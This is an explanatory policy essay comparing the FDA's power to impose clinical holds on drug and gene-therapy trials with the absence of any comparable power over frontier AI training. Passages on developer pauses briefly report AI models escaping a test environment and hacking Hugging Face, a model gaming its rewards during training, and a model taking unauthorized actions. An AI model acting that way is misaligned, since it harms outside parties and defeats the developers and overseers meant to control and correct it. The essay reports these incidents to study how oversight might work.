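# Why drug regulators can halt a class of treatments and no one has the same power over frontier AI training

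## What does it mean to halt a class of treatments, and what would it mean for AI?

On 14 January 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped every active American trial that used retroviruses to carry new genes into patients' blood stem cells. It acted after a second child who had received such a treatment in France developed a leukaemia-like illness. The agency's notice applied the halt "irrespective of the disease condition" (reproduced in Third World Network, *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials*, 2003). An FDA official estimated that it covered 27 trials.

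Companies that train frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, have no comparable regulator. A training run, the computation that produces such a model, can last for months, and Congress has given no US agency a power designed to stop one. It is harder to say whether a power designed for another purpose could be used instead, largely because "halt" has a fairly exact meaning in drug law but covers several different acts in AI.

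### How a drug reaches patients

The FDA decides which drugs may be tested on people in the United States and which may be sold there. Each trial has a sponsor, which is the company, institution or person legally responsible for it. Before anyone takes the drug, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. The IND contains animal study results, manufacturing details, the trial plan and any data from earlier use in people. The agency's reviewers then have 30 days to examine it, according to the FDA's public guide *Step 3*.

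Drug trials put more people at risk in each successive phase. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people over several months, mainly to learn how much of it the body can tolerate. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 people for one to four years and provides most of the safety data, since a small trial can easily miss an uncommon side effect. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs get past Phase 1, and about a third of those in Phase 2 go on to Phase 3.

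A sponsor that wants to sell the drug then files a marketing application. According to the Hemophilia Federation of America's *What is a Drug, as Defined by the FDA?*, the FDA either approves the application or sends a complete response letter describing its deficiencies. Phase 4 studies continue while an approved drug is on the market.

A clinical hold interrupts this sequence. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines it as an order to the sponsor to delay a proposed trial or suspend one under way. During a hold on a running trial, researchers may not give the drug to new subjects, and the FDA expects them to take existing patients off it unless the agency specifically allows treatment to continue. Officials can give the order by telephone. The sponsor may not restart until the FDA tells it the hold is over.

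Most holds apply to one drug or one trial. The 2003 hold applied to a modality, a type of treatment defined by how it works, regardless of the disease it treats. One modality is gene therapy with retroviral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry a gene into the patient's cells. Doctors can use it to treat quite different illnesses.

### How developers build, use and release a frontier model

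The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean very large amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This computation adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

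Post-training refines the model, often through reinforcement learning, in which the developer's software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other software to make a usable system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the model GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and filters. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

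The stages overlap. Pre-training is one enormous computation, while post-training is a series of smaller ones that developers can continue after a model's release to improve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power during use. A ban only on new pre-training runs would therefore still let developers make existing models considerably more capable.

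A developer can put a finished model to use without selling it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes this from development because the system is already doing productive work. Systems used internally often have fewer safeguards than those offered to customers. Some developers use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to change experimental code or launch its own training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

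Release makes the model available to outsiders. A developer can host it and let customers send requests over the internet, or can publish the weights, after which anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. A developer that hosts a model can also limit who gets access at first. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, released some models to selected partners first.

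### Four things that "halting AI" can mean

A government could try to stop a training run, forbid a developer to use a finished model internally, forbid its release, or order a released model off the market. Drug law has close equivalents for only some of these actions.

Stopping a training run would resemble suspending a clinical trial in that both interrupt development before a product reaches the market. But a clinical hold only forbids giving a drug to people, and the developer can still make it. Training is how a model is made, so on that view an order to stop training is not a true counterpart to a clinical hold and is closer to an order that stops chemists from synthesising a compound.

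Events in 2026 weaken this objection but do not remove it. During an evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People outside OpenAI therefore bore some of the risk of a product still under test, and unlike participants in a drug trial, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability.

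A training run is also easier to interrupt than a trial in one respect, because developers save copies of the weights as they go and can resume from them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company threw away three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after seeing that the model had learned to game its rewards, then resumed from an earlier copy. The lost time may be expensive, but no patient has to stop a treatment.

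**Barring internal deployment** of an AI system is most like putting a hold on a proposed drug trial. In both cases the product exists, the public cannot buy it, and a limited group is about to use it under the developer's supervision. But regulators can see less in the AI case, according to Kwon and Casper. Drug companies must give the FDA detailed protocols and results before and during testing, whereas an AI developer can use a system internally without the market entry, customer complaints or press coverage that would tell outsiders it exists.

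The comparison between clinical trials and internal use of a model breaks down, though, because the two have different purposes. A sponsor runs a trial to find out whether a drug is safe and works, while a developer uses a model internally because the work is valuable, and some of that work goes into the next model. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI wrote roughly 90% of the company's internal code. Drug regulation has no real equivalent of an unapproved product that helps design its successor. An order against releasing a model could therefore leave its most consequential use untouched.

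**Barring release.** A ban on releasing a model would closely match the FDA's refusal to approve a marketing application, since both keep a finished product from the public. An AI regulator could in principle also restrict release only in part, by permitting hosted access while forbidding publication of the weights, or by limiting access to named customers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats the choice among such forms of release as one that should depend on the level of risk.

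**Withdrawing a released model.** The equivalent for a drug is withdrawing its approval, after which the company can no longer lawfully sell it. The developer of a hosted model can simply switch off access, and in June 2026 the US government used export-control law to force two released models offline. Withdrawal has no good equivalent for a model with published weights. Patients use up the remaining stock of a withdrawn drug, but copies of the weights stay on other people's machines and work as well as ever.

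### One product or a whole class

An order can stop many trials without halting a class of treatments. Halim reported in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle* that the FDA suspended all eight gene therapy trials at the University of Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy in January 2000. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old participant in one of them, had died four months earlier. According to the Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, the agency found "numerous serious deficiencies" in the oversight and monitoring of that study, which raised concern for subjects in the institute's other trials. The eight trials were linked by the people running them, so another institution could continue with a similar treatment.

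A class-wide hold applies to all treatments that share a particular feature, regardless of sponsor. It therefore affects sponsors who have done nothing wrong and products with no record of harm, because regulators infer that a harm seen in one product could occur in others that work by the same mechanism. This makes a class-wide hold more protective than halting a single product, but also harder to justify.

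Likewise, an order against one AI model, or against everything one company trains, would leave other companies free to continue. A class-wide halt would cover every model with some shared feature, whoever built it, and someone would have to choose that feature. Amodei has proposed using capability. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match.

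Capability is a harder boundary to apply than modality. The FDA can tell from a trial's paperwork, before anyone receives a dose, whether the treatment uses a retrovirus. A developer may learn what a model can do only after training much of it. When OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that its Astra models might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules, it was already training and testing them. The amount of computation in a planned training run is easier to know in advance, but it is a weaker indicator of danger.

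### A power to halt and a choice to stop

Two federal agencies oversaw gene therapy in 2003. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, could make recommendations, but the FDA could stop trials, as BioWorld noted at the time. Most of what the press has called a pause in AI has been a developer's own decision, which no agency recommended or ordered.

AI companies have made several such decisions. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run "remains on hold". Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks that summer. At the end of November, it put off pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

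These pauses stopped actual training, which shows that stopping is technically possible, but they have little else in common with a clinical hold. OpenAI chose what to pause, set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them, while a sponsor under a hold has to satisfy the FDA. One company's pause also doesn't bind another. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's decision and argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether voluntarily or because they are required to. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her remarks, there was no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would do so.

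Some of the people making these choices also want the other kind of halt to exist. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei, who signed it, does not want a general stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes legislation that would slow development and block particular models under stated conditions.

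As of early December 2026, Congress has three bills before it, one still a discussion draft, that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law. Release is already more complicated. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) applies the word "licensing" to a federal framework whose text the administration had not published. The claim that no one can halt frontier AI therefore needs to be tested separately for training, internal use, release and withdrawal, because the answer differs between them.

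## What gives the FDA the legal power to stop a trial?

The FDA's power to stop a trial begins with a ban on moving unapproved drugs between states. Section 355(a) of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. Breaking that rule is a prohibited act under Section 331(d) of the same title and carries criminal penalties. This is a default prohibition, a rule that forbids an activity unless the law or a regulator permits it. A company that ships an unapproved drug to a hospital in another state breaks the law even if the drug harms nobody.

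On its own, the ban on shipping unapproved drugs would prevent new drugs from being approved, because a sponsor needs trial results to win approval and would need approval to ship the drug to a trial. Section 355(i) therefore requires the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, to write regulations exempting drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by qualified experts. The Secretary may attach conditions, such as requiring the sponsor to get each investigator (the doctor who runs a trial at a given site) to agree in writing not to pass the drug to anyone else.

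An IND is the sponsor's request for this exemption from the shipping ban, according to the FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026), a procedure for staff at the agency's biologics centre. Under the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, an IND goes into effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold or lets the trial start sooner. Until the IND is in effect, the sponsor may not begin the trial and no investigator may give anyone the drug. Once it is, the sponsor may ship the drug to the investigators named in the IND, but still may not sell it commercially.

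So the FDA doesn't normally have to approve a trial. If it does nothing for 30 days, the trial may go ahead. (One exception is emergency research on patients who cannot consent, which needs written authorisation.)

This arrangement also explains why the FDA can impose a hold so quickly. A hold in the first 30 days keeps the exemption from taking effect, and a later one suspends the sponsor's existing permission. The FDA doesn't have to prove in either case that the sponsor did anything wrong. The FDA's *Guidance for Industry and Clinical Investigators*, which mainly concerns holds after misconduct, notes that the agency can also impose one for unreasonable risk when there is no evidence of misconduct or a serious violation. A regulator without a default prohibition has to find a law that the developer has broken, or a separate power to forbid something otherwise lawful.

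### How the ban came to cover testing

Congress built this system in stages, mostly after disasters. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the government seize adulterated or mislabelled drugs but required no review before sale. In 1937 a company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous liquid related to antifreeze. It had not tested the product on animals or people, and more than 100 people died. The agency historian Junod writes in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that the FDA could remove the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none.

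The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit safety data before selling a new drug. But a company could start selling the drug if the FDA had not responded within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180. The act also let the FDA make rules for investigational drugs, but the agency did not use that authority to regulate trials until 1961. Until then, drug testing could be very casual. William Goodrich, once the FDA's chief counsel, recalled company representatives handing samples to local doctors, who wrote back that they had tried the drug on eight patients and "they all got along fine".

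Thalidomide exposed a gap in American drug law, because the control on sales did not prevent harm from testing. This sedative, popular in Europe, caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. The FDA had not approved it for sale, because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, had concerns. But the sponsor had sent samples to thousands of American doctors, who gave them to patients without saying that the drug was experimental. Junod puts the number of affected children born in the United States at more than a dozen. An AI law that covered only the release of models would leave a similar gap.

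Congress then passed the 1962 Drug Amendments quickly and unanimously. They ended the 60-day default for sales, so a company now needed the FDA's explicit approval, and they required evidence that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also gave the agency authority over every stage of testing and required researchers to obtain subjects' informed consent. The FDA's 1963 regulations set up the IND system.

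### Why gene therapy needed no new law

Congress did not have gene therapy in mind when it passed the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. When companies began to develop gene therapies commercially, manufacturers asked the FDA how it would regulate them. The agency replied in October 1993 with a notice, *Application of Current Statutory Authorities to Human Somatic Cell Therapy Products*, stating that the existing statutes were "sufficiently broad in scope to encompass these new products".

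The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a drug largely by its purpose, as an article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, regardless of how it works. The Public Health Service Act defines a biological product partly by example, listing products such as viruses, serums, vaccines and blood, and adding any "analogous product" used against disease or injury. A gene therapy that uses a viral vector meets both definitions, while one made by chemical synthesis is a drug but not a biological product. Anyone who wants to test either kind in people needs an investigational new drug application (IND).

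The notice also gave examples, including blood-forming stem cells, taken from bone marrow or blood, that a manufacturer has genetically modified. The FDA halted this kind of product in January 2003. By then, researchers had known for more than nine years that these treatments fell under the agency's rules. However, an ordinary bone marrow transplant, in which doctors do little to the cells, needed no application for approval at the time.

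The FDA also read the ban on interstate shipment broadly. It concluded that a gene therapy needs an IND or an approved licence even if a single hospital makes and uses it and the finished product never leaves the state. In the agency's view, a patient who carries the product into another state in their own body creates the necessary link to interstate commerce, and for some offences it is enough that an ingredient crossed a state line.

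The agency used the same reasoning in July 2001, when it wrote to researchers about human cloning and about transferring ooplasm, the part of an egg cell that contains mitochondrial genes. The FDA (2001) told them that using such genetically manipulated cells in people was a clinical investigation and required an IND. The agency didn't need a new law from Congress to issue either document, but both relied on its own reading of its statutes, which a court could in principle have read more narrowly.

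### The hold power and its grounds

The FDA was placing trials on hold before any regulation described the practice. It codified the procedure in 1987, and Congress wrote the power into statute in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. Under section 355(i)(3) of the U.S. Code, the Secretary may "at any time" prohibit a sponsor from conducting an investigation after determining that the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the safety of the subjects. The Secretary must consider the investigators' qualifications, what is known about the drug, the design of the trial, the disease and the subjects' health. The Secretary may also establish other reasons by regulation. Congress expressly included reasons already in the regulations, so the 1987 grounds remained in force with clear statutory backing.

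Those grounds, with later additions, are now in section 312.42 of the regulations. The FDA may put a Phase 1 trial on hold if it finds that:

- the trial exposes subjects, or would expose them, to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury";
- the investigators lack the training and experience to run it;
- the investigator brochure, which informs the doctors about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
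- the IND contains too little information to assess the risks to subjects; or
- the trial is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, but excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring.

Neither the statute nor the regulation sets a threshold for unreasonable risk. Officials must consider the disease and the subjects' health, so the same side effect could be acceptable in a trial for people with a fatal cancer but unacceptable in healthy volunteers. The agency therefore has a lot of discretion, although it must specify the information it relied on.

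Insufficient information may be the most useful ground for a hold when a regulator faces something new. The FDA does not have to show that a drug is dangerous if the sponsor has not supplied enough evidence to tell. The FDA's public examples of reasons for a hold include impurities not defined well enough to assess the hazard, animal data that do not support the planned dose, and a plan to dose all the subjects at once when the product could well cause an unpredictable acute reaction.

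The FDA can also stop a Phase 2 or Phase 3 trial if its plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, which explains the final 1987 rule, records that several commenters objected to this ground when it was proposed. They argued that the agency had no mandate to stop a trial merely because it thought the science was poor. The FDA replied that a badly designed trial exposes people to risk for results of no scientific or regulatory value. It accepted that "clearly deficient" put a substantial burden on the agency, and said this would keep it from imposing holds over trivial design problems.

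One commenter wanted the design test to apply in Phase 1 as well, because nobody can judge a trial's safety, the commenter argued, without judging its science. The FDA declined because it wanted to remove obstacles to innovation at the earliest stage. It expected few poorly designed trials to get through as a result, and it would still have reviewed those for safety.

The regulations give the FDA more freedom to halt studies that are not designed to be "adequate and well-controlled", the standard for evidence that a drug works. It can put such a study on hold if it is drawing patients away from a better one, if there isn't enough of the drug for both, or if another drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk. It can also do so if the head of the agency decides that the study would not be in the public interest. So some holds are meant to protect good evidence, or the public more generally,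 and have little to do with danger to the people in that study.

A hold can also be narrow. Under the FDA's staff procedure, a full hold delays or suspends every study under an IND, while a partial hold covers a particular study or part of one and lets the rest continue. A commenter on the proposed rule objected that it would be unreasonable to halt a study with six investigators because one of them was unqualified. The agency agreed that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's work, and changed the rule so that every hold order must identify the studies it covers.

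The FDA still uses this power on gene therapy trials. In January 2026, BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'* listed a report that Regenxbio faced holds on its gene therapy trials for MPS I and MPS II, two inherited metabolic disorders. The FDA was then approaching its target date for deciding on one of the company's gene therapies, RGX-121.

### Imposing and lifting a hold

Most disagreements about a trial never lead to a hold. Reviewers can send comments or ask for more data at any point, but under the eCFR rules these are only advisory unless they come with a hold order. If the FDA finds a problem that might justify a hold, the agency must first try to resolve it with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. According to the FDA's 2000 guidance on responding to holds, discussion resolves most potential holds, particularly those about inadequate patient monitoring.

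At the biologics centre, which handles gene therapies, the director of the relevant clinical division decides whether to impose a hold, after a team of reviewers makes a recommendation. The decision does not go to the head of the agency or to a court. For a new IND, FDA procedure calls for the recommendation to reach the director at least two business days before the 30 days run out. A member of staff then tells the sponsor by telephone, email or fax and briefly explains why. If nobody can reach the sponsor by telephone about a running trial, staff send the order in writing and may schedule a call afterwards. The sponsor can ask for clarification on that call but cannot use it to argue against the hold.

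Commenters on the proposed rule thought its procedure was far too informal for an order that could wreck a development plan. One asked for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold and longer notice of any other hold. Another accepted that a safety hold might have to take effect at once, but wanted every other hold to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a hearing.

The FDA refused both requests. It argued that its reviewers had little time because a trial could begin 30 days after the sponsor gave notice, and the sponsor could then significantly change the trial's direction or scope without telling the agency in advance. The argument is convincing when subjects are in danger, since the agency needs a quick way to stop a trial that can start without approval. It is weaker when the hold is for poor design, where a few days' notice might hurt nobody. In those cases, the demanding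 "clearly deficient" test is the main protection for sponsors.

The FDA agreed to give reasons for a hold, and wrote into the rule its existing practice of explaining briefly at first and in writing later. But it also extended its deadline for the written explanation from 15 days to 30.

To get a hold lifted, the sponsor has to correct the problem or otherwise satisfy the FDA that the trial can proceed. The 1997 act gives the agency 30 days to answer a written request to lift a hold. In practice, the 30 days start only when the FDA has what it considers a complete response to every issue in its hold letter. The agency set a goal of answering at least 75% of complete responses on time in the 1998 fiscal year and 90% from 1999 to 2002.

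What happens when a deadline passes depends on the stage:

| Stage | Time limit | If the time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews a new IND | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| FDA explains a hold in writing | 30 days | The regulation states no consequence |
| FDA answers a complete response | 30 days | The hold continues |
| Sponsor answers a proposal to terminate the IND | 30 days | The FDA terminates the IND |
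| All trials under an IND remain on hold | 1 year | The FDA may make the IND inactive |
| An IND remains inactive | 5 years | The FDA may propose to terminate it |

FDA delays therefore help the sponsor before a trial starts but hurt it during a hold. Under its guidance, the agency only has to telephone the sponsor about how the review is going if it misses the deadline for answering a complete response. The trial stays suspended while the sponsor waits, even if the sponsor asks the agency to reconsider.

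### Ending the permission altogether

A hold is temporary, at least in principle. The FDA can also terminate an IND under section 312.44. The sponsor must then end every trial under that IND and recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug.

Termination depends more on how the sponsor has behaved. Besides unreasonable risk, the grounds include departing substantially from the trial plan, promoting the drug commercially, making an untrue statement of material fact and failing to report serious side effects promptly. In later phases, the FDA can also propose termination on convincing evidence that the drug doesn't work.

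The sponsor gets more protection before a termination than before a hold. The FDA has to propose the termination in writing and give the sponsor 30 days to submit a correction or explanation. If the FDA rejects the response, the sponsor has 10 days to request a formal hearing within the agency.

If continuing a trial presents "an immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals", the director of the FDA's drug or biologics centre must terminate the IND at once, and the hearing comes afterwards. The FDA originally proposed a test of significant danger to the public health, but a commenter asked for tighter wording and the agency largely agreed, so the final test concerns danger to individuals. The FDA can later reinstate the IND if the sponsor shows that it has removed the danger.

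### What makes a sponsor obey

A sponsor that continues a trial during a hold loses the exemption, because the regulations allow the use of an investigational drug only while the sponsor complies with them. Shipping more of the drug then violates the original ban. Failing to keep the records or make the reports that section 355(i) requires is a separate offence.

The government then has three remedies. It can ask a federal court for an injunction ordering the sponsor to stop. It can seize the drug, because the seizure provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Seizure*, covers products that section 355 bars from interstate commerce. It can also prosecute under section 333 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, which sets a maximum of one year in prison, a $1,000 fine or both for a first offence, and three years and $10,000 for a repeat offence or one committed with intent to defraud or mislead. The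 FDA can impose a hold without going to court, but it needs a court to punish a sponsor that ignores the hold.

Fines of that size would not trouble a large drug company. The sponsor has a stronger commercial reason to comply, because it needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug. A marketing application must contain full reports of the trials that tested whether the drug is safe and effective, so a company that ignored a hold would have to submit its results to the agency that imposed it.

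A sponsor that ran a trial without the FDA's permission would need other people to take part. The sponsor usually pays for and organises a trial, while doctors at hospitals and universities treat the patients and have their own legal duties. The eCFR rules forbid an investigator to give anyone an investigational drug before the IND is in effect, and allow the drug to be used in a trial only if each investigator complies with the rules. Every investigator also signs a form naming the research site and the institutional review board, the committee responsible for protecting the subjects there. According to Junod, investigators commit to following the plan the board has approved, supervising the work personally and reporting harmful events to the sponsor.

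A sponsor that ignored the FDA would have to find doctors willing to break their own obligations, at institutions whose boards would let them. An AI company can train a model with its own staff on its own computers, so comparable outsiders would not automatically be there to help enforce a government order to stop.

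## What do sponsors owe the regulator, and how can they contest a hold?

The FDA has no staff on the hospital ward during a trial, so it usually learns about problems from the sponsor, which is required to report them. The sponsor, in turn, learns about them from the investigators who treat the patients. Much of the regulation on investigational drugs governs this reporting, because the power to stop a trial is useful only if the agency finds out about problems in time.

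### What the sponsor has to report

Sponsors first give the regulator information in the investigational new drug application (IND), which includes the trial plan and manufacturing details. A doctor who wants to test another company's drug depends on that company for much of this information, and some suppliers won't provide an investigator brochure, according to *Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs*.

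Once the IND is in effect, the eCFR rules require the sponsor to amend it before starting a new study, raising the dose beyond the plan or dropping a test that monitors safety. The sponsor doesn't have to wait another 30 days, and may go ahead as soon as it has sent the amendment to the FDA and an institutional review board has approved the change. In Phase 1, it has to report in advance only changes that significantly affect subjects' safety, and can leave other significant changes for its annual report. If subjects seem to face an immediate hazard, the sponsor can change the trial first and tell the FDA afterwards.

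Harmful reactions have tighter deadlines. Under section 312.32, the sponsor must send the FDA a safety report if a reaction meets all of these conditions:

- it is serious, for example because it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or disables them;
- it is unexpected, because the investigator brochure does not list it or lists only a milder form; and
- some evidence suggests that the drug caused it.

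The sponsor must submit the report within 15 calendar days of deciding that the reaction qualifies. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must also notify the FDA within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information. A sponsor that decides slowly can therefore delay the start of the 15-day period, but not the start of the 7-day period.

Causation is the hardest condition to judge. One case of liver injury is enough for a report, because liver injury is uncommon and known to be strongly associated with drugs. But a single death from the disease under treatment is weak evidence that the drug was responsible. For events like that, the sponsor has to compare the groups in the trial and report if the event is more frequent among people who received the drug. This spares the FDA many reports about patients who were already very ill. It also means that the sponsor, which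 would lose most from a hold, makes the first judgement about causation.

The sponsor must also review animal studies, scientific papers and reports from foreign regulators, and it has the same 15 days to report any finding that suggests a significant risk to people, whoever did the research. It must send safety reports to the FDA and to every investigator it supplies with the drug. A report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, so the sponsor has one less reason to withhold information.

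Each year, the sponsor also sends a progress report. It lists every subject who died, with the cause, and every subject who dropped out in connection with an adverse event, even if nobody thought the drug caused it. It summarises new animal results and significant manufacturing changes, and gives the plan for the coming year.

A sponsor that determines its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk must end the affected trials without waiting for the FDA to act. It must do so as soon as possible, and within five working days at most, then tell the agency, the review boards and every investigator who has ever taken part. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was voluntary, whereas a drug company that reached a comparable conclusion about its product would break the law by continuing. A weakness of this duty is that the five days start only when the sponsor itself makes the determination.

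The FDA can check what sponsors tell it by inspecting and copying a trial's records at any reasonable time. The sponsor must record who received each shipment of the drug, along with the date, quantity and batch, and must stop shipping the drug to any investigator who fails to produce records. A sponsor can transfer these duties to a contract research organisation, a company that runs trials for others, but the contractor then faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor if it fails to carry them out.

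### What investigators and ethics boards add

Investigators have a broader duty to report than sponsors do. They must immediately tell the sponsor about any serious adverse event, whether or not they think the drug caused it, and must say whether there is a reasonable possibility that it did. They report events the trial is designed to count, such as deaths in a survival study, on the protocol's schedule unless the drug looks responsible. The sponsor therefore starts with a doctor's written opinion on causation, and if it ignored that opinion, it would have to explain why to an inspector.

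Investigators keep a case history for each subject, including those who did not receive the drug, with dated consent forms and medical notes. The sponsor must appoint a monitor to follow the trial's progress. If an investigator departs from the plan, the sponsor must either promptly bring them back into compliance or stop sending them the drug, end their role in the trial and notify the FDA.

Even if the FDA does not object within 30 days, a trial cannot start until an institutional review board has also approved it. The board continues to review the trial while it runs. Investigators must promptly report to the board any unanticipated problem involving risks to subjects "or others", so the board also considers risks to people outside the trial.

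A sponsor could in principle take a rejected study to a more lenient board. This is difficult to do quietly for emergency research on patients who cannot consent, because if a board refuses such a study on ethical grounds, the sponsor must tell the FDA and any other boards and investigators it has asked to take on an equivalent study.

### From a death to a hold

In 2013 a patient with a blood cancer or a related bone marrow disorder died of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after taking an experimental drug called tosedostat with an older cancer drug. The FDA then stopped new enrolment in tosedostat trials, according to BioCentury's *Tosedostat* (2013). The trial was investigator-sponsored, which means that the investigator's side also carried the sponsor's duties. In the more usual arrangement, where a company is the sponsor, the current rules set these limits for an unexpected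 death that the drug may have caused:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the sponsor about the death | Investigator | Immediately |
| Tell the review board | Investigator | Promptly |
| Notify the FDA | Sponsor | 7 days from first hearing of it |
| Send a safety report to the FDA and all investigators | Sponsor | 15 days from deciding that it qualifies |
| Supply further data the FDA asks for | Sponsor | 15 days from the request |
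| Order a hold | FDA | No deadline |
| Explain the hold in writing | FDA | 30 days from the order |
| Submit a complete response | Sponsor | No deadline |
| Decide on the response | FDA | 30 days from receiving it |

The FDA should therefore know about such a death within about a week. It has no deadline for acting, and the trial can continue until the agency or the sponsor stops it. But in an emergency, the FDA can order a hold by phone the same day.

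In the tosedostat case, the FDA asked for more data on the patient who died, a review of all heart problems, mild or severe, among people treated with the drug, and a new analysis of its benefits and risks. One death in a very ill patient who was taking two drugs is weak evidence about either drug. Halting enrolment limited the number of people exposed while the company looked for milder cases that might show a pattern.

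### How a sponsor can contest a hold

To get a hold lifted, a sponsor usually sends the FDA a complete response, which must contain nothing unrelated to the hold. The FDA's guidance from 2000 asked sponsors to print "CLINICAL HOLD COMPLETE RESPONSE" in large bold type on the cover letter. If reviewers think something is missing, they must say what it is within 30 days. If the sponsor sends extra material during the review, the FDA may start a new 30-day period.

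A sponsor that thinks the FDA is wrong can ask it to reconsider under section 312.48 of the regulations. In a scientific dispute, the sponsor first talks to the reviewers and can then request a meeting with them and their managers. That request goes to the director of the review division, who is usually the official responsible for the hold. The sponsor may bring its own consultants and suggest outside experts, though the agency decides whether to invite those experts. An ombudsman handles procedural complaints, such as unanswered enquiries. The FDA commits to resolving differences "as quickly and amicably as possible", but the section sets no deadline and gives no one outside the agency the power to lift a hold.

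The sponsor's remaining option is to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a federal court set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". The trial normally stays suspended during the lawsuit.

### Vanda v. FDA

Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued the FDA over a partial hold in 2019. The company was testing its drug tradipitant for gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly, and wanted patients who had completed a Phase 2 trial to be able to keep taking it for 52 weeks. According to its complaint (Vanda Pharmaceuticals, 2019), the disagreement began in May 2018, when FDA officials told the company that it first had to run a nine-month toxicity study in a non-rodent species, which in practice meant dogs. In December 2018 the FDA imposed the partial hold, which prevented Vanda from studying the drug in people for longer than 12 weeks.

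Vanda argued that the FDA had never found tradipitant to pose an unreasonable risk and had only cited an international guidance document with no legal force. It also said the study would waste dogs' lives. In an open letter quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the company wrote that longer-term treatment for gastroparesis was "urgently needed".

The FDA replied that existing animal studies showed "troubling indications of toxicity", FDAnews' *Court Rules in Favor of FDA Over Partial Clinical Hold* reported. Short trials might be safe enough, but the agency wanted to see whether the signs worsened with longer dosing in animals before allowing longer dosing in people. A 12-week Phase 3 trial went ahead under the hold.

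About six weeks after Vanda sued, the FDA persuaded the court to send its decision back to the agency for reconsideration. Vanda supported this but wanted the judge to lift the hold at the same time, according to Koblitz's *A Doggone Shame for Vanda* (2019). The FDA reached the same decision and explained it at much greater length.

Judge John Bates ruled for the FDA on 31 January 2020. In his *Memorandum Opinion*, he attributed the hold to the agency's conclusion that it could not properly assess the risks of long-term use. Insufficient information is itself a ground for a hold, so Vanda had little basis for complaining that the FDA had not found an unreasonable risk.

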